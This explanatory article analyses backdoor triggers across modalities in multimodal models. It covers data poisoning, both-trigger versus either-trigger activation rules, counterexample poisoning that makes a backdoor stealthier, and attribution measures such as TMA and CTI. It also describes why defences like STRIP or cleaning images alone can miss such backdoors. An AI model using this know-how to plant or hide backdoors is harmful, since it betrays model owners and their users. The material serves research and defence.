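# Backdoor triggers across input modalities in multimodal models

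## What a backdoor with triggers in several modalities is

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works as its owner expects unless the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model gives an output that the attacker picked in advance, such as a wrong label, a fixed sentence or a particular picture. Early research dealt with models that take one kind of input. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) gave the example of a face recognition system in which anyone wearing a particular type of glasses could set off the backdoor.

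Many newer models take several kinds of input, or modalities, such as text, images, sound and the position readings of a robot arm. An attacker can put a trigger in each one, and it is then not obvious which triggers activate the backdoor. It may need all of them, any one of them, or one in particular, with the others having no effect. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) published what they believed to be the first study of backdoors in multimodal models, using systems that answer questions about pictures.

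An image editor, for example, takes a photograph and a written instruction ("make the sky darker") and returns an altered photograph. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, planted backdoors in such an editor. In one of their trigger pairs, the image trigger was a pair of eyeglasses added to the photograph and the text trigger was the word "anonymous"; the attacker's output was a picture of a cat. Given an ordinary photograph and instruction, the editor makes the requested edit, but when the backdoor fires, it returns the cat regardless of the instruction.

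### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

A model learns from examples that pair an input with the output it should give. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to shrink the loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from those in the examples. The attacker poisons some examples by adding a trigger to the input and putting the chosen output in place of the correct one. Training then minimises a sum:

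total loss = average loss on clean examples + λ × average loss on poisoned examples

The factor λ is the weight of the poisoned term. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that read images and text, sets λ to 1 for an attacker who can only supply data, because such an attacker can't control the training procedure. If both terms are small, the model behaves correctly without the trigger and gives the attacker's output with it, so ordinary accuracy tests reveal little about the backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues found that a backdoor lowered a text model's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 91.68% to 91.01%.

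All of this research uses two quantities. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. ASR has to be compared with a baseline, because a model with no backdoor sometimes gives that output too. In the news experiment, such a model had an ASR of 25% because the attacker's target was one of the ordinary topics. Walmer and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out questions for which any of ten human annotators had given the attacker's answer.

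Multimodal experiments commonly use poisoning rates between 1% and 10%, but a percentage can mislead readers about how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million and of 13 billion parameters, though the larger model trained on over 20 times as much data. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the larger model's data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple, with low-stakes effects. The models read only text, so a new experiment would be needed to show whether 250 samples are enough for an image editor.

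### Who can plant one

Wen and colleagues distinguish between a data provider, a model owner who trains and deploys the model, and the end users. The data provider is the attacker and secretly adds a few poisoned examples to the training set, making the owner the first victim. Walmer and colleagues instead assume that a user obtains a finished model from a malicious supplier. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, make a similar assumption and give the supplier full control of the data and the training.

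This difference matters for backdoors with several triggers because a malicious supplier can test which triggers the model responds to and retrain it if the result isn't what they wanted. A data provider normally has one attempt and must accept however much the model learns to rely on each trigger during the owner's training.

A backdoor can also come from a supplier of the model's parts. Developers rarely build a multimodal model from scratch. They reuse image encoders, scrape web data and add small trained adapters. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes attacks through each of these, including one in which a compromised image encoder passes its backdoor to models that other developers build on it.

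### How a multimodal model is built

Jain and colleagues break a multimodal model's computation into three steps. An encoder for each modality turns the raw input into a list of numbers, Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ). Fusion combines these lists into a joint representation, Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ). An output stage then turns Z into the answer. Fusion can simply join the lists end to end, or it can use cross-attention, in which the content of one modality influences how much weight the parts of another receive.

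In a chat model that reads images, a large language model produces the output. The image encoder uses a different internal number format, so a small network called the connector converts the encoder's output into the format the language model reads. The user's text doesn't need this conversion. Image editors like the one in Wang and colleagues' experiments are instead diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from it in many steps. One encoder compresses the photograph, another processes the instruction, and the denoising network receives both encoders' outputs.

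A trigger word reaches the point of fusion as the same discrete token every time, but an image trigger must first pass through an encoder that may not have learned to detect it. In the question-answering systems that Walmer and colleagues studied, all visual information passed through a pretrained object detector whose weights were fixed. If the detector's output didn't reflect the trigger patch, the rest of the model couldn't learn to respond to it.

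### The four activation rules

With one trigger for the photograph and one for the instruction, an input can be in four states. The table gives the editor's output in each state under four possible rules.

| Trigger in photograph | Trigger in instruction | Text-only rule | Image-only rule | Either-trigger rule | Both-trigger rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | edit | edit | edit | edit |
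| no | yes | cat | edit | cat | edit |
| yes | no | edit | cat | cat | edit |
| yes | yes | cat | cat | cat | cat |

The four rules agree in the first and last rows and differ only in the two middle rows, where a single trigger is present. No other rule has the same first and last rows, because each middle row has two possible outcomes, which gives four combinations.

The same contrast appears in research on text models. *LoRAScan* (2026) distinguishes multi-trigger backdoors, in which each trigger works independently, from composite backdoors, which need every trigger, or key, to be present. Walmer and colleagues treat a backdoor that needs both triggers as a single backdoor with several keys.

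Trained models seldom follow a rule exactly, so each row of the table has a success rate between 0 and 100%. The middle rows give the single-trigger success rates, which are the ASR when one modality carries its trigger and the other is clean. Walmer and colleagues report them as image-only and question-only ASR. Huang and colleagues use the term "false triggered rate", because activation by a single trigger is an error for an attacker who wants a both-trigger backdoor, though it would be a success for one who wants an either-trigger backdoor.

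Wang and colleagues point out that evaluations have typically reported success only for inputs with all triggers present, which is the last row, where the four rules are indistinguishable. They test all four rows and summarize the results with two measures, Trigger Modality Attribution for each modality's contribution and Cross-Trigger Interaction for what the triggers gain or lose when combined.

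### What the training data settle

The simplest way to plant a backdoor with two triggers is joint-only poisoning, which puts both triggers into every poisoned example. The clean examples then cover the first row of the table, and the poisoned ones cover the last. The middle rows never occur in training, so a model that followed any of the four rules would fit the data perfectly. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on other factors, such as how clearly each encoder represents its trigger and which trigger the model learns first.

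In mixed poisoning, some poisoned examples carry one trigger and others carry both, and all of them are paired with the attacker's chosen output, a cat. Counterexamples carry one trigger but keep the correct edit, which teaches the model that one trigger is not enough.

| Trigger present | Joint-only poisoning | Mixed poisoning | Joint poisoning with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | edit | edit | edit |
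| instruction only | no example | cat | edit |
| photograph only | no example | cat | edit |
| both | cat | cat | cat |
| Rules that fit the data | all four | either-trigger | both-trigger |

The attacker needs both kinds of counterexample. If the attacker supplies only those with the trigger in the instruction, the data rule out the text-only and either-trigger rules, but the image-only rule still fits as well as the both-trigger rule. The number of incomplete trigger combinations also grows quickly with more modalities. Huang and colleagues count 2ⁿ − 2 of them for n triggers. With three modalities, six combinations are unseen, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit joint-only data equally well.

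The names used in the literature make this easy to miss. Wang and colleagues call joint-only poisoning "AND poisoning" and mixed poisoning "OR poisoning". These terms describe which triggers the attacker put into the training examples, but they are easily mistaken for the rule the model learns. Wen and colleagues use "AND logic" for a rule enforced with a training set that covers all four combinations of present and absent triggers, including the counterexamples. "AND" therefore refers to two different kinds of data set, and only the second specifies a backdoor that requires both triggers. Walmer and colleagues found that joint-only training generally produced a model that fired on one trigger alone, usually the one in the language. Text has also dominated in most later work.

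Their remedy was counterexamples. A few months earlier, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) had done something similar with text alone. It used pairs of rare tokens as triggers and added a term to the loss so that neither token would activate the backdoor by itself.

A model may not learn a rule even when it is the only one that fits the training data. Huang and colleagues trained a text model, GPT-J-6B, to label emotions, with one key in the instruction and one in the message. The instruction key alone set off the backdoor on 35.11% of inputs when each set of counterexamples was half the size of the fully triggered set, and on 3.44% when the sets were equal in size. Wen and colleagues combined a trigger word with a condition on text length, and report that the word could still dominate the weaker length signal even though their data contained all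 four combinations of the two conditions.

These choices also affect what a stated poisoning rate means, so papers that report the same rate can differ widely in how many examples train the backdoor. Wang and colleagues apply their rate to each of the three groups in mixed poisoning, so "5%" means 15% of the training set there but 5% in joint-only poisoning. Walmer and colleagues report a total of 1% that includes the counterexamples, so only about a third of 1% of the training set has the attacker's answer.

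### Why the division matters

The rule determines which inputs an attacker must control. If the image editor follows the text-only rule, the attacker needs access only to the instruction, and Wang and colleagues note that the trigger could be a rare word or even an extra space appended to the prompt. An outsider who can publish a photograph but cannot change what users type cannot use such a backdoor, and would need the image-only or either-trigger rule. Under the both-trigger rule, the attacker must control the photograph and the instruction in the same request.

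Whether a backdoor needs either trigger or both also affects how often it fires by accident, which can expose it. If each trigger appears by chance in one request out of 1,000, independently of the other, an either-trigger backdoor misfires about twice in 1,000 requests and a both-trigger backdoor once in a million. Walmer and colleagues regard this stealth as the main advantage of requiring both triggers. But the one-in-a-million rate depends on the triggers being independent. A trigger object in the photograph and a word that names it would appear together far more often than the product of their separate rates.

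Some attackers want ordinary users to set the backdoor off. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) uses everyday words as triggers, so the backdoor fires whenever a user happens to write one. In one of Wen and colleagues' scenarios, the backdoor fires when a conversation passes a certain length, which happens without anyone intending it. Requiring a second trigger would hinder attacks like these.

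Finding a backdoor and disabling it are separate problems for a defender, and what each requires depends on the trigger rule. Under the both-trigger rule, cleaning the photographs alone disables the backdoor, but a search that tries suspicious photographs with clean instructions will find nothing. Under the either-trigger rule, such a search can succeed, but the defender has to clean both the photographs and the instructions to disable the backdoor. Under the text-only rule, searching or cleaning the photographs will neither find the backdoor nor disable it.

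Huang and colleagues tested STRIP, an image-side check, on their image-and-text models. STRIP overlays a suspect image with other pictures and flags the input if the model's answer hardly changes, on the theory that a trigger keeps the answer the same. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean inputs, it caught fewer than 30% of the triggered ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models relied heavily on the written question, so answers to clean inputs often stayed the same under the overlays too.

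## How the contribution of each trigger is measured

To find out which triggers a backdoored model responds to, a tester runs the same inputs through it four times: clean, with the image trigger alone, with the text trigger alone, and with both. The results fill in the four rows of the activation table. Walmer and colleagues ran the single-trigger tests to tell whether a model had learned both triggers or only one.

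### Why the joint success rate is not enough

Under all four activation rules, the model outputs the cat when both triggers are present, so the success rate in that condition, called the joint rate, can't show which rule the model follows.

A real example comes from robot-control models, which receive camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state, meaning the positions of its joints. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built a backdoor that was supposed to need a state trigger and an image trigger together. On a cube-sorting task, it succeeded on 79% of test frames with both triggers and on 0% with an incomplete pair. On a pick-and-place task, the rates were 43% and 46%. The complete pair therefore did no better than an incomplete one on the second task, and with 100 test frames the three-point difference could easily be chance. The 43% alone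 would have suggested a weaker backdoor that still worked as designed.

The single-trigger runs must use the same trigger as the joint run. Syeda and Elmahallawy's image trigger is the sum of two faint patterns, and their partial-image test applies only one of them, at half the combined strength. A low rate in that test therefore doesn't show whether the full image trigger would be enough by itself.

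The runs must also use the same inputs. Suppose that, out of 100 inputs, the image trigger alone works on 20 and the text trigger alone works on 80. The image trigger's 20 may all be among the text trigger's 80, or they may be the 20 that the text trigger missed. If the triggers don't interfere with each other, both together will work on 80 inputs in the first case and 100 in the second.

With three modalities, measurement takes eight runs, six of them with partial combinations of triggers. Syeda and Elmahallawy list all six (each trigger alone and each pair) for a backdoor with state, image and text triggers. They report unwanted activation as a single "secondary" success rate, which covers either partial triggers or a condition in which a special word in the instruction suppresses the backdoor. This rate was 0% for the three-trigger backdoor, but they describe that as the result under suppression,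 so it doesn't show what each partial combination does.

### Scoring a picture

A classifier either gives the attacker's label or doesn't, but an image editor can return a picture that is only partly changed, so Wang and colleagues use a graded score. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn each output picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, and is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

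Let S be the set of modalities that carry their triggers. The value of S for a given input is

v(S) = similarity of the output to the attacker's target − similarity of the output to the clean reference

The clean reference is the picture the editor should have produced. Wang and colleagues compute v for each of the four conditions: v(∅) for the clean input, v(I) for the image trigger alone, v(T) for the text trigger alone, and v(I,T) for both triggers.

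Suppose the target cat and the clean reference have a similarity of 0.5. If the editor's output on the clean input matches the clean reference, v(∅) = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If the editor returns the exact target cat when both triggers are present, v(I,T) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The full effect of the backdoor is the difference between these values, 1. In general, when the target and the clean reference have similarity c, a perfect backdoor has an effect of 2(1 − c). The scale of the measurement therefore depends on how different the target is from the clean reference.

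### From four runs to TMA and CTI

Three differences describe what the triggers did to an input:

- a = v(I) − v(∅), the effect of the image trigger alone
- b = v(T) − v(∅), the effect of the text trigger alone
- j = v(I,T) − v(∅), the effect of both together

Dividing j between the triggers is difficult when j differs from a + b. Wang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It adds the members one at a time, records how much the total rises when each one joins, and averages over all possible orders. Here the members are the modalities and the earnings are the backdoor effect. For modality m out of M, the formula is

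φₘ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with m added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of modalities that excludes m, and |S| is the number of modalities in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the modalities in which exactly the members of S come before m.

With two modalities there are only two orders, image first or text first, and each has a weight of one half. When the image trigger comes first, it raises the value by a. When it comes second, it raises the value from that of the text trigger alone to that of both, which is j − b. Trigger Modality Attribution (TMA) is the average of the two cases:

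TMA image = ½a + ½(j − b)

TMA text = ½b + ½(j − a)

The two Shapley values add up to j, so they divide the whole effect between the triggers. Wang and colleagues calculate both values for each input in the validation set and then average them over the set.

Cross-Trigger Interaction (CTI) is what remains after subtracting the separate effects from the joint one:

CTI = j − a − b = v(I,T) − v(I) − v(T) + v(∅)

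Replacing j in the formula for the image trigger with a + b + CTI gives a simple relation between the two measures:

TMA image = ½a + ½(a + CTI) = a + CTI/2

The same steps give TMA text = b + CTI/2. Each TMA value is therefore the effect of the trigger alone plus half the interaction. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, state the same identity for any two-modality Shapley value. It also works in reverse, so a reader can recover two more informative numbers from a published TMA and CTI:

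effect of a trigger alone = TMA − CTI/2

effect it adds when the other trigger is already present = TMA + CTI/2

The table shows the values that different rules would produce if the full effect of the backdoor were 1.

| Rule | Image alone | Text alone | Both | TMA image | TMA text | CTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-trigger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Either-trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
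| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Text-only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image-only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

TMA is the same in the first three rows, although the attacker needs both triggers in one case and can use either one in another. An even split in TMA shows only that the triggers play symmetrical parts, so CTI is needed to tell these cases apart. An uneven split is more informative. A text-only backdoor, for example, has a TMA near 0 for the image and near 1 for the text, with a CTI near 0.

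The additive row describes an editor in which each trigger moves the picture halfway to the cat. Averaging can also produce the same values. If half of the inputs follow the both-trigger rule and the other half follow the either-trigger rule, each trigger alone has an average effect of 0.5, the pair has an effect of 1, and the average CTI is 0, even though no single input is additive. An even mixture of image-only and text-only inputs gives the same averages. Reporting the distribution of values across inputs would distinguish these cases.

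### A published result worked backwards

Wang and colleagues report the following averages for the eyeglasses and "anonymous" triggers, with mixed poisoning at a rate of 5%:

- TMA image: 0.1200
- TMA text: 0.7376
- CTI: −0.2174

Half of the CTI is −0.1087, and subtracting it from each TMA gives the effects of the triggers alone.

| Condition | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Image trigger alone | 0.1200 + 0.1087 | 0.2287 |
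| Text trigger alone | 0.7376 + 0.1087 | 0.8463 |
| Both triggers | 0.1200 + 0.7376 | 0.8576 |
| Image trigger added to text | 0.8576 − 0.8463 | 0.0113 |
| Text trigger added to image | 0.8576 − 0.2287 | 0.6289 |

The image trigger alone has about a quarter of the text trigger's effect. When the instruction already contains the word "anonymous", adding the eyeglasses raises the effect by only 0.0113, or 1.3% of the total, so an attacker who can write the instruction gains almost nothing by also altering the photograph.

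TMA assigns the image trigger 14% of the total effect, far more than the 1.3%, because the Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the triggers. In one of those orders, the image trigger comes first, with no text trigger to make it redundant. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A defender who wants to know how much cleaning the photographs would help against an attacker who uses both triggers needs the 0.0113. If the attacker can only alter photographs, the relevant number is 0.2287.

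### Why a negative CTI need not mean interference

In the worked example, the joint effect of the two triggers (0.8576) is smaller than the sum of their separate effects (1.0750). A ceiling on the effect can cause this shortfall even if the triggers don't interfere with each other. If the text trigger already turns the output into the target cat, adding the image trigger can't increase the effect on that input. CTI is therefore negative for every input on which either trigger alone would have worked.

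For this reason, two unrelated triggers would have a negative CTI. Suppose the image trigger fires on a share p of inputs and the text trigger fires independently on a share q. An input with both triggers produces the cat if at least one of them fires, so the joint rate is p + q − pq and CTI is −pq. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.5, CTI is −0.2, although neither trigger weakens the other. A CTI of zero is therefore the wrong benchmark for unrelated triggers whose effects are all-or-nothing.

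The published CTI of −0.22 is close to this benchmark. If a complete change of picture counts as 1, independent triggers with separate effects of 0.2287 and 0.8463 would have a CTI of −0.19. The ceiling probably doesn't fully explain the remaining difference. With joint-only poisoning at 10%, the same pair of triggers had a total effect of 1.00, so the total effect had some room to rise above 0.8576. An independent image trigger would have added about 0.035 by working on some of the inputs that the text trigger missed, but the actual gain was a third of that. Wang and colleagues found a similar overlap in their sample pictures, where the text trigger succeeded on every input where the image trigger did.

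Strictly speaking, the image trigger interferes with the text trigger only if adding it makes the backdoor weaker than it is with the text trigger alone, which happens when TMA image + CTI/2 is below zero. Wang and colleagues call the combination of triggers "slightly counterproductive", but this quantity lies between −0.003 and 0.067 across their published settings. Their results are good evidence that the image trigger is redundant, but very weak evidence that it weakens the backdoor.

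### What the two measures leave open

TMA values can exceed 1, so they can't be read as percentages. Wang and colleagues report text values of 1.0033 for the stop-sign trigger and 1.0036 for the "latte coffee" trigger. Such values are possible because a perfect backdoor has an effect of 2(1 − c), where c is the similarity between the target and the clean reference, and this exceeds 1 whenever c is below 0.5. If TMA is 0.9 for one target picture and 0.8 for another, the triggers may therefore be equally reliable, and the difference may come from the pictures. Dividing each value by the total effect would remove the difference in scale, but the shares would be hard to interpret if one trigger had a negative value.

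The values also depend on which outputs CLIP scores as similar. An output equally similar to the cat and the clean reference has v = 0, halfway between a perfect clean output and a perfect cat, so a garbled picture that resembles neither could count as a half-activated backdoor. The image trigger's effect of 0.2287 might come from a complete change on about a quarter of the inputs or from a slight change on all of them. The single-trigger success rate would distinguish these cases.

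Part of that effect could come from the eyeglasses themselves. Wang and colleagues' clean examples train the editor to reproduce the photograph unchanged, so when the backdoor does not fire, the editor would presumably keep any added eyeglasses in its output. That output would differ from a clean reference without eyeglasses, and CLIP might register the difference. Running the same four conditions on an editor without a backdoor would show how much of the effect to subtract.

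TMA measures how much a trigger contributes in a model that has learned both triggers, so a low TMA doesn't show that the model can't learn that trigger. When Wang and colleagues trained an editor on the eyeglasses trigger alone, the attack succeeded on 60.9% of triggered inputs. A trigger that contributes little alongside a stronger one may therefore work reasonably well on its own.

Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* that Shapley values are usually reported as single estimates, although they vary with the training data and the fitted model. They calculate a Shapley value for each input in a held-out set and use the spread to build an interval for new inputs. Their method measures how useful each modality is for prediction and trains a separate predictor for every subset of modalities, so it would need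 changes to measure triggers in one finished model. Wang and colleagues' table also gives averages without intervals, so a difference such as 0.0045 against 0.0060 in an image trigger's TMA may mean nothing. An interval over inputs would help, but researchers would have to train several editors from different random starting points to see whether another training run would divide the effect in the same way.

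### Three or more triggers

For M modalities, Wang and colleagues define CTI as the joint value minus the sum of the single-trigger values, plus (M − 1) times v(∅). With three triggers, CTI adds the three pairwise interactions to the three-way interaction, so positive and negative interactions can cancel.

CTI can be 0 even when some of the triggers interact. For example, a model with image, sound and text triggers might give the attacker's output if the text trigger is present, or if the image and sound triggers are present together. The text trigger alone has an effect of 1, the image and sound triggers each have an effect of 0 alone, and all three together have an effect of 1, so CTI is 1 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 0.

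TMA doesn't resolve this. With three modalities, a trigger can be added first, second or last, and the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/3 to its effect alone, 1/6 to its effect after each of the other two, and 1/3 to its effect after both. This gives 2/3 for text and 1/6 each for image and sound. A model in which the three triggers contributed 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 with no interaction would have the same TMA and CTI. The two models differ in the separate runs. With image and sound triggers and clean text, for example, the effect is 1 in the first model and 1/3 in the second.

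*SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) defines an interaction score for any subset of the modalities. The score is the Shapley value of the subset, treated as a single member, minus the sum of the Shapley values that its parts have when each appears without the others in the subset. In the example, the score is +½ for image and sound, and −½ for each pair that includes text. These scores correctly show that image and sound need each other and that text makes either of them redundant. The calculation uses the same eight conditions as TMA, so it needs no extra runs.

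### Measures built for ordinary inputs

Researchers had methods for measuring how much a model relies on each modality before anyone applied them to triggers. Most measure how a model uses ordinary pictures and sentences, and their results don't automatically apply to backdoors.

Hu and colleagues use Shapley values with accuracy in place of v. To remove one modality, they replace its input with zeros; to remove both, they use the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Their score for the cooperation of two modalities has the same form as CTI. They tested it on a task in which a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they treated each sentence as a separate modality. For a model that combined the sentences at the start, the scores were 21.34 for the first sentence, 38.25 for the second and 42.52 for cooperation. The first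 sentence's score is almost exactly half the cooperation score, so by the identity above it contributed practically nothing by itself, as expected, because it doesn't show how the second sentence relates to it.

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) object to basing such scores on accuracy. If a model uses a picture but still answers wrongly, removing the picture doesn't lower its accuracy, so the picture appears to have had no influence. A similar problem arises when a model has to decide whether a picture and a caption match. If a picture of a dog has a caption about a cat, the correct answer is "no match", and it remains correct after the picture is removed. They think that reliance on accuracy may explain why two studies from 2021 disagreed over whether image-and-text models depend more on text or on images.

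MM-SHAP hides different combinations of words and image patches and uses the changes in the model's output to calculate a Shapley value for each piece. It then adds up the absolute values for each modality and reports each total as a share of the whole. Hiding every combination would take too long, so for a picture and caption with 40 pieces MM-SHAP samples 81 combinations. TMA needs only four runs for two modalities and is exact for the input tested.

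MM-SHAP in its present form is unsuitable for triggers because it takes absolute values. Syeda and Elmahallawy's models have one instruction word that helps switch the backdoor on and another that switches it off, and MM-SHAP would count both as influence from text. It also has no separate term for interaction, so the both-trigger and either-trigger rules could each appear as an even split between modalities. Finally, it adds up all the pieces of an input, which mixes the effect of a one-word trigger with the effects of the ordinary words around it.

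Hasić and colleagues replace an input with a realistic alternative instead of hiding or zeroing it. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, searches for a small edit to the image and text that changes a classifier's prediction. It then pairs the original image with the edited text, and the original text with the edited image, and measures how strongly the classifier favours its original prediction for each pair. It reports an image effect, a text effect and an interaction, without dividing the interaction between the modalities.

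Several measures were tested on two classifiers whose dominant modality was known in advance. Each input combined a picture of a handwritten digit with a text record containing a number. One classifier predicted the digit in the picture, and the other predicted the number in the text. The table gives the percentages that three measures assigned to the image, the text and their interaction.

| Measure | Image classifier: image / text / interaction | Text classifier: image / text / interaction |
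|---|---|---|
| SHAPE | 10.0 / 2.2 / 87.8 | 4.2 / 91.6 / 4.2 |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0 / 55.0 / none reported | 35.4 / 64.6 / none reported |
| Counterfactual attribution | 87.7 / 4.9 / 7.3 | 4.8 / 88.5 / 6.7 |

MM-SHAP ranked the image first on only 28% of the image classifier's inputs, while counterfactual attribution identified the right modality on every input for both classifiers. InterSHAP, an earlier measure that also keeps the interaction separate, did too. Hasić and colleagues designed this test for their own method, counterfactual attribution, and used only 100 inputs per classifier, but the errors it found are large enough to matter.

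SHAPE attributed 87.8% to interaction in the image classifier, even though the classifier needed only the picture. The likely cause is the zeroed text, which was absent from the classifier's training. If this unfamiliar input disrupted the classifier, its accuracy would collapse until the text was restored, and the text and picture would appear to interact. Backdoor tests can avoid this problem by replacing the triggered photograph or instruction with the same one without its trigger, which is a familiar kind of input.

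Adapting these measures to triggers takes three changes. The score has to be based on the attacker's output instead of the correct answer, which SHAPE uses. Removing a modality has to mean removing only its trigger and leaving the rest of the photograph or sentence in place. The result has to keep the sign of each effect and report the interaction. Hu and colleagues note that their scores work with functions other than accuracy. With these changes and the attack success rate as its score, SHAPE would amount to TMA and CTI measured in percentage points, except that SHAPE divides by overall performance. That version would not depend on CLIP, but it would need a cut-off for when a picture counts as the cat.

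TMA and CTI require the tester to already know the triggers. Counterfactual attribution may help with this limitation. Hasić and colleagues tested their method on a marker similar to an image trigger, a 3 × 3 patch in the corner of the picture that indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs. They kept the cases in which the classifier followed the marker against the other evidence. The image's average share of the attribution was 74.9% in these cases and 39.6% in inputs without a marker, and the edits that changed the prediction overlapped closely with the marker's position. The search took 45 to 71 seconds per input, which would be slow for live requests but feasible for an audit.

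This method could misclassify a backdoor that needs both triggers as image-only. Removing either trigger is enough to change the prediction, so the search may stop after editing only the image. The edited and original texts are then identical, so the text effect and the interaction are both zero, and the method assigns the whole effect to the image. To avoid this, the search would have to continue until it had removed the text trigger too, which is difficult when nobody knows that there is one.

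## Question-answering models that need both triggers

Walmer and colleagues released their study in December 2021 and presented it the following year at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They tried to plant a backdoor that follows the both-trigger rule in models for visual question answering (VQA), which take a photograph and a question about it and return a short answer. In their main experiments, the text trigger was the word "consider" at the start of the question. The image trigger was a small square patch in the centre of the photograph, a tenth as wide as the photograph's shorter side. With both present, the model should answer "wallet" to any question. Because "wallet" is so rarely correct, a model without a backdoor would almost never give that answer, and the baseline success rate is close to zero.

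### The frozen detector

For each photograph, the frozen object detector kept the 36 boxes most likely to contain an object and passed the answering model a list of numbers describing each box. Freezing the detector lets developers process each photograph once and store the result. Walmer and colleagues assumed that the detector came from a trusted source and the attacker couldn't change it.

The detector didn't learn to find plain coloured squares. When Walmer and colleagues looked at one detector's output, they found that such squares often produced no new box. In other photographs the square did get a box, but the label varied. For example, the detector sometimes labelled a blue square as a blue sign and a magenta one as a lit screen. The word "consider" didn't have this problem. Walmer and colleagues called this difference an imbalance in "signal clarity" and proposed it as the reason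 their first models responded to the word and ignored the square.

The bottleneck also limits what any training method can achieve. If the patch doesn't change the detector's output for a photograph, the answering model must treat a question containing "consider" the same way with or without the patch. Over a whole test set, the gap between the ASR and the question-only ASR therefore can't exceed the share of photographs in which the patch changes the detector's output. This gap corresponds to TMA + CTI/2 for the image trigger.

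### Two remedies and what each contributed

One way to make a model require both triggers was to add counterexamples, which contain only one trigger and keep the correct answer. Walmer and colleagues used examples with only the image trigger and examples with only the trigger word, each in the same number as the examples with both. A model that gave the attacker's answer whenever the trigger word appeared would therefore get all the word-only examples wrong, which made up a third of the poisoned set.

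The other remedy was to design patches that the detector would consistently recognise as a particular object with a particular attribute, such as purple flowers. The detector stayed the same, but its output now contained a clear sign of the patch.

They also trained models without the counterexamples, using both kinds of patch, which separates the effects of the two remedies. Each row of the table averages eight models that started from different random weights. The last column is the ASR minus the question-only ASR.

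| Patch | Counterexamples | ASR (%) | Image-only ASR (%) | Question-only ASR (%) | Gain from the patch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Optimized | no | 99.99 | 0.02 | 98.15 | 1.84 |
| Plain | yes | 78.47 | 0.05 | 22.69 | 55.78 |
| Optimized | yes | 98.29 | 0.22 | 1.09 | 97.20 |

Without counterexamples, the optimized patch made almost no difference, and the backdoor still depended only on the text trigger. With counterexamples, the model used even the plain patch, but the backdoor still activated on more than a fifth of questions that had the trigger word but no patch. Combining counterexamples with the optimized patch removed most of these false activations and raised the ASR by 20 points. CTI, calculated from success rates with a clean baseline of zero, rises from 0 in the first row to 97 points in the last, as the backdoor changes from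 needing only the text trigger to needing both triggers.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models without counterexamples had three times as many fully triggered examples. This difference can't explain the result, because the models with counterexamples and a total poisoning rate of 5% had even more fully triggered examples, yet their question-only ASR for the plain patch was only 16.77%.

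### Does signal clarity explain the failure?

Missed detections explain the failure well for the plain patch. If the detector's output omits the patch in many photographs, an image-only or both-trigger rule can't fit those training examples, but a text-only rule fits all of them. Training therefore favors relying on the trigger word.

That explanation is harder to apply to the optimized patch. Walmer and colleagues also planted backdoors with a single trigger, and the optimized patch succeeded on 97.28% of inputs, compared with 61.21% for the plain patch and 100% for the word. So the detector registered the optimized patch, and the answering model could learn it. But after joint-only training with the same patch and the word, the patch alone succeeded on only 0.02% of inputs. Evidently, a model can learn a trigger when it is the only one, yet rely on a different trigger when trained with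 both.

Walmer and colleagues take these results as support for their explanation because the word is still more reliable than the patch. They may be right if a three-point advantage is enough evidence. But the model might instead learn the word sooner and then have little left to gain from the patch, and success rates measured after training can't distinguish between these possibilities. Wang and colleagues later found a similar pattern in their image editor, where image triggers that worked alone added little to text triggers.

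Once counterexamples forced the model to use the patch, it used the patch about as well as a model trained with the patch as its only trigger. The patch's gain in the table was 97.20 points for the optimized version and 55.78 for the plain one, close to their success rates as single triggers. The detector therefore seems to explain most of the difficulty that remained after the counterexamples, but not the model's original preference for the word.

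### Patch type, size and number of examples

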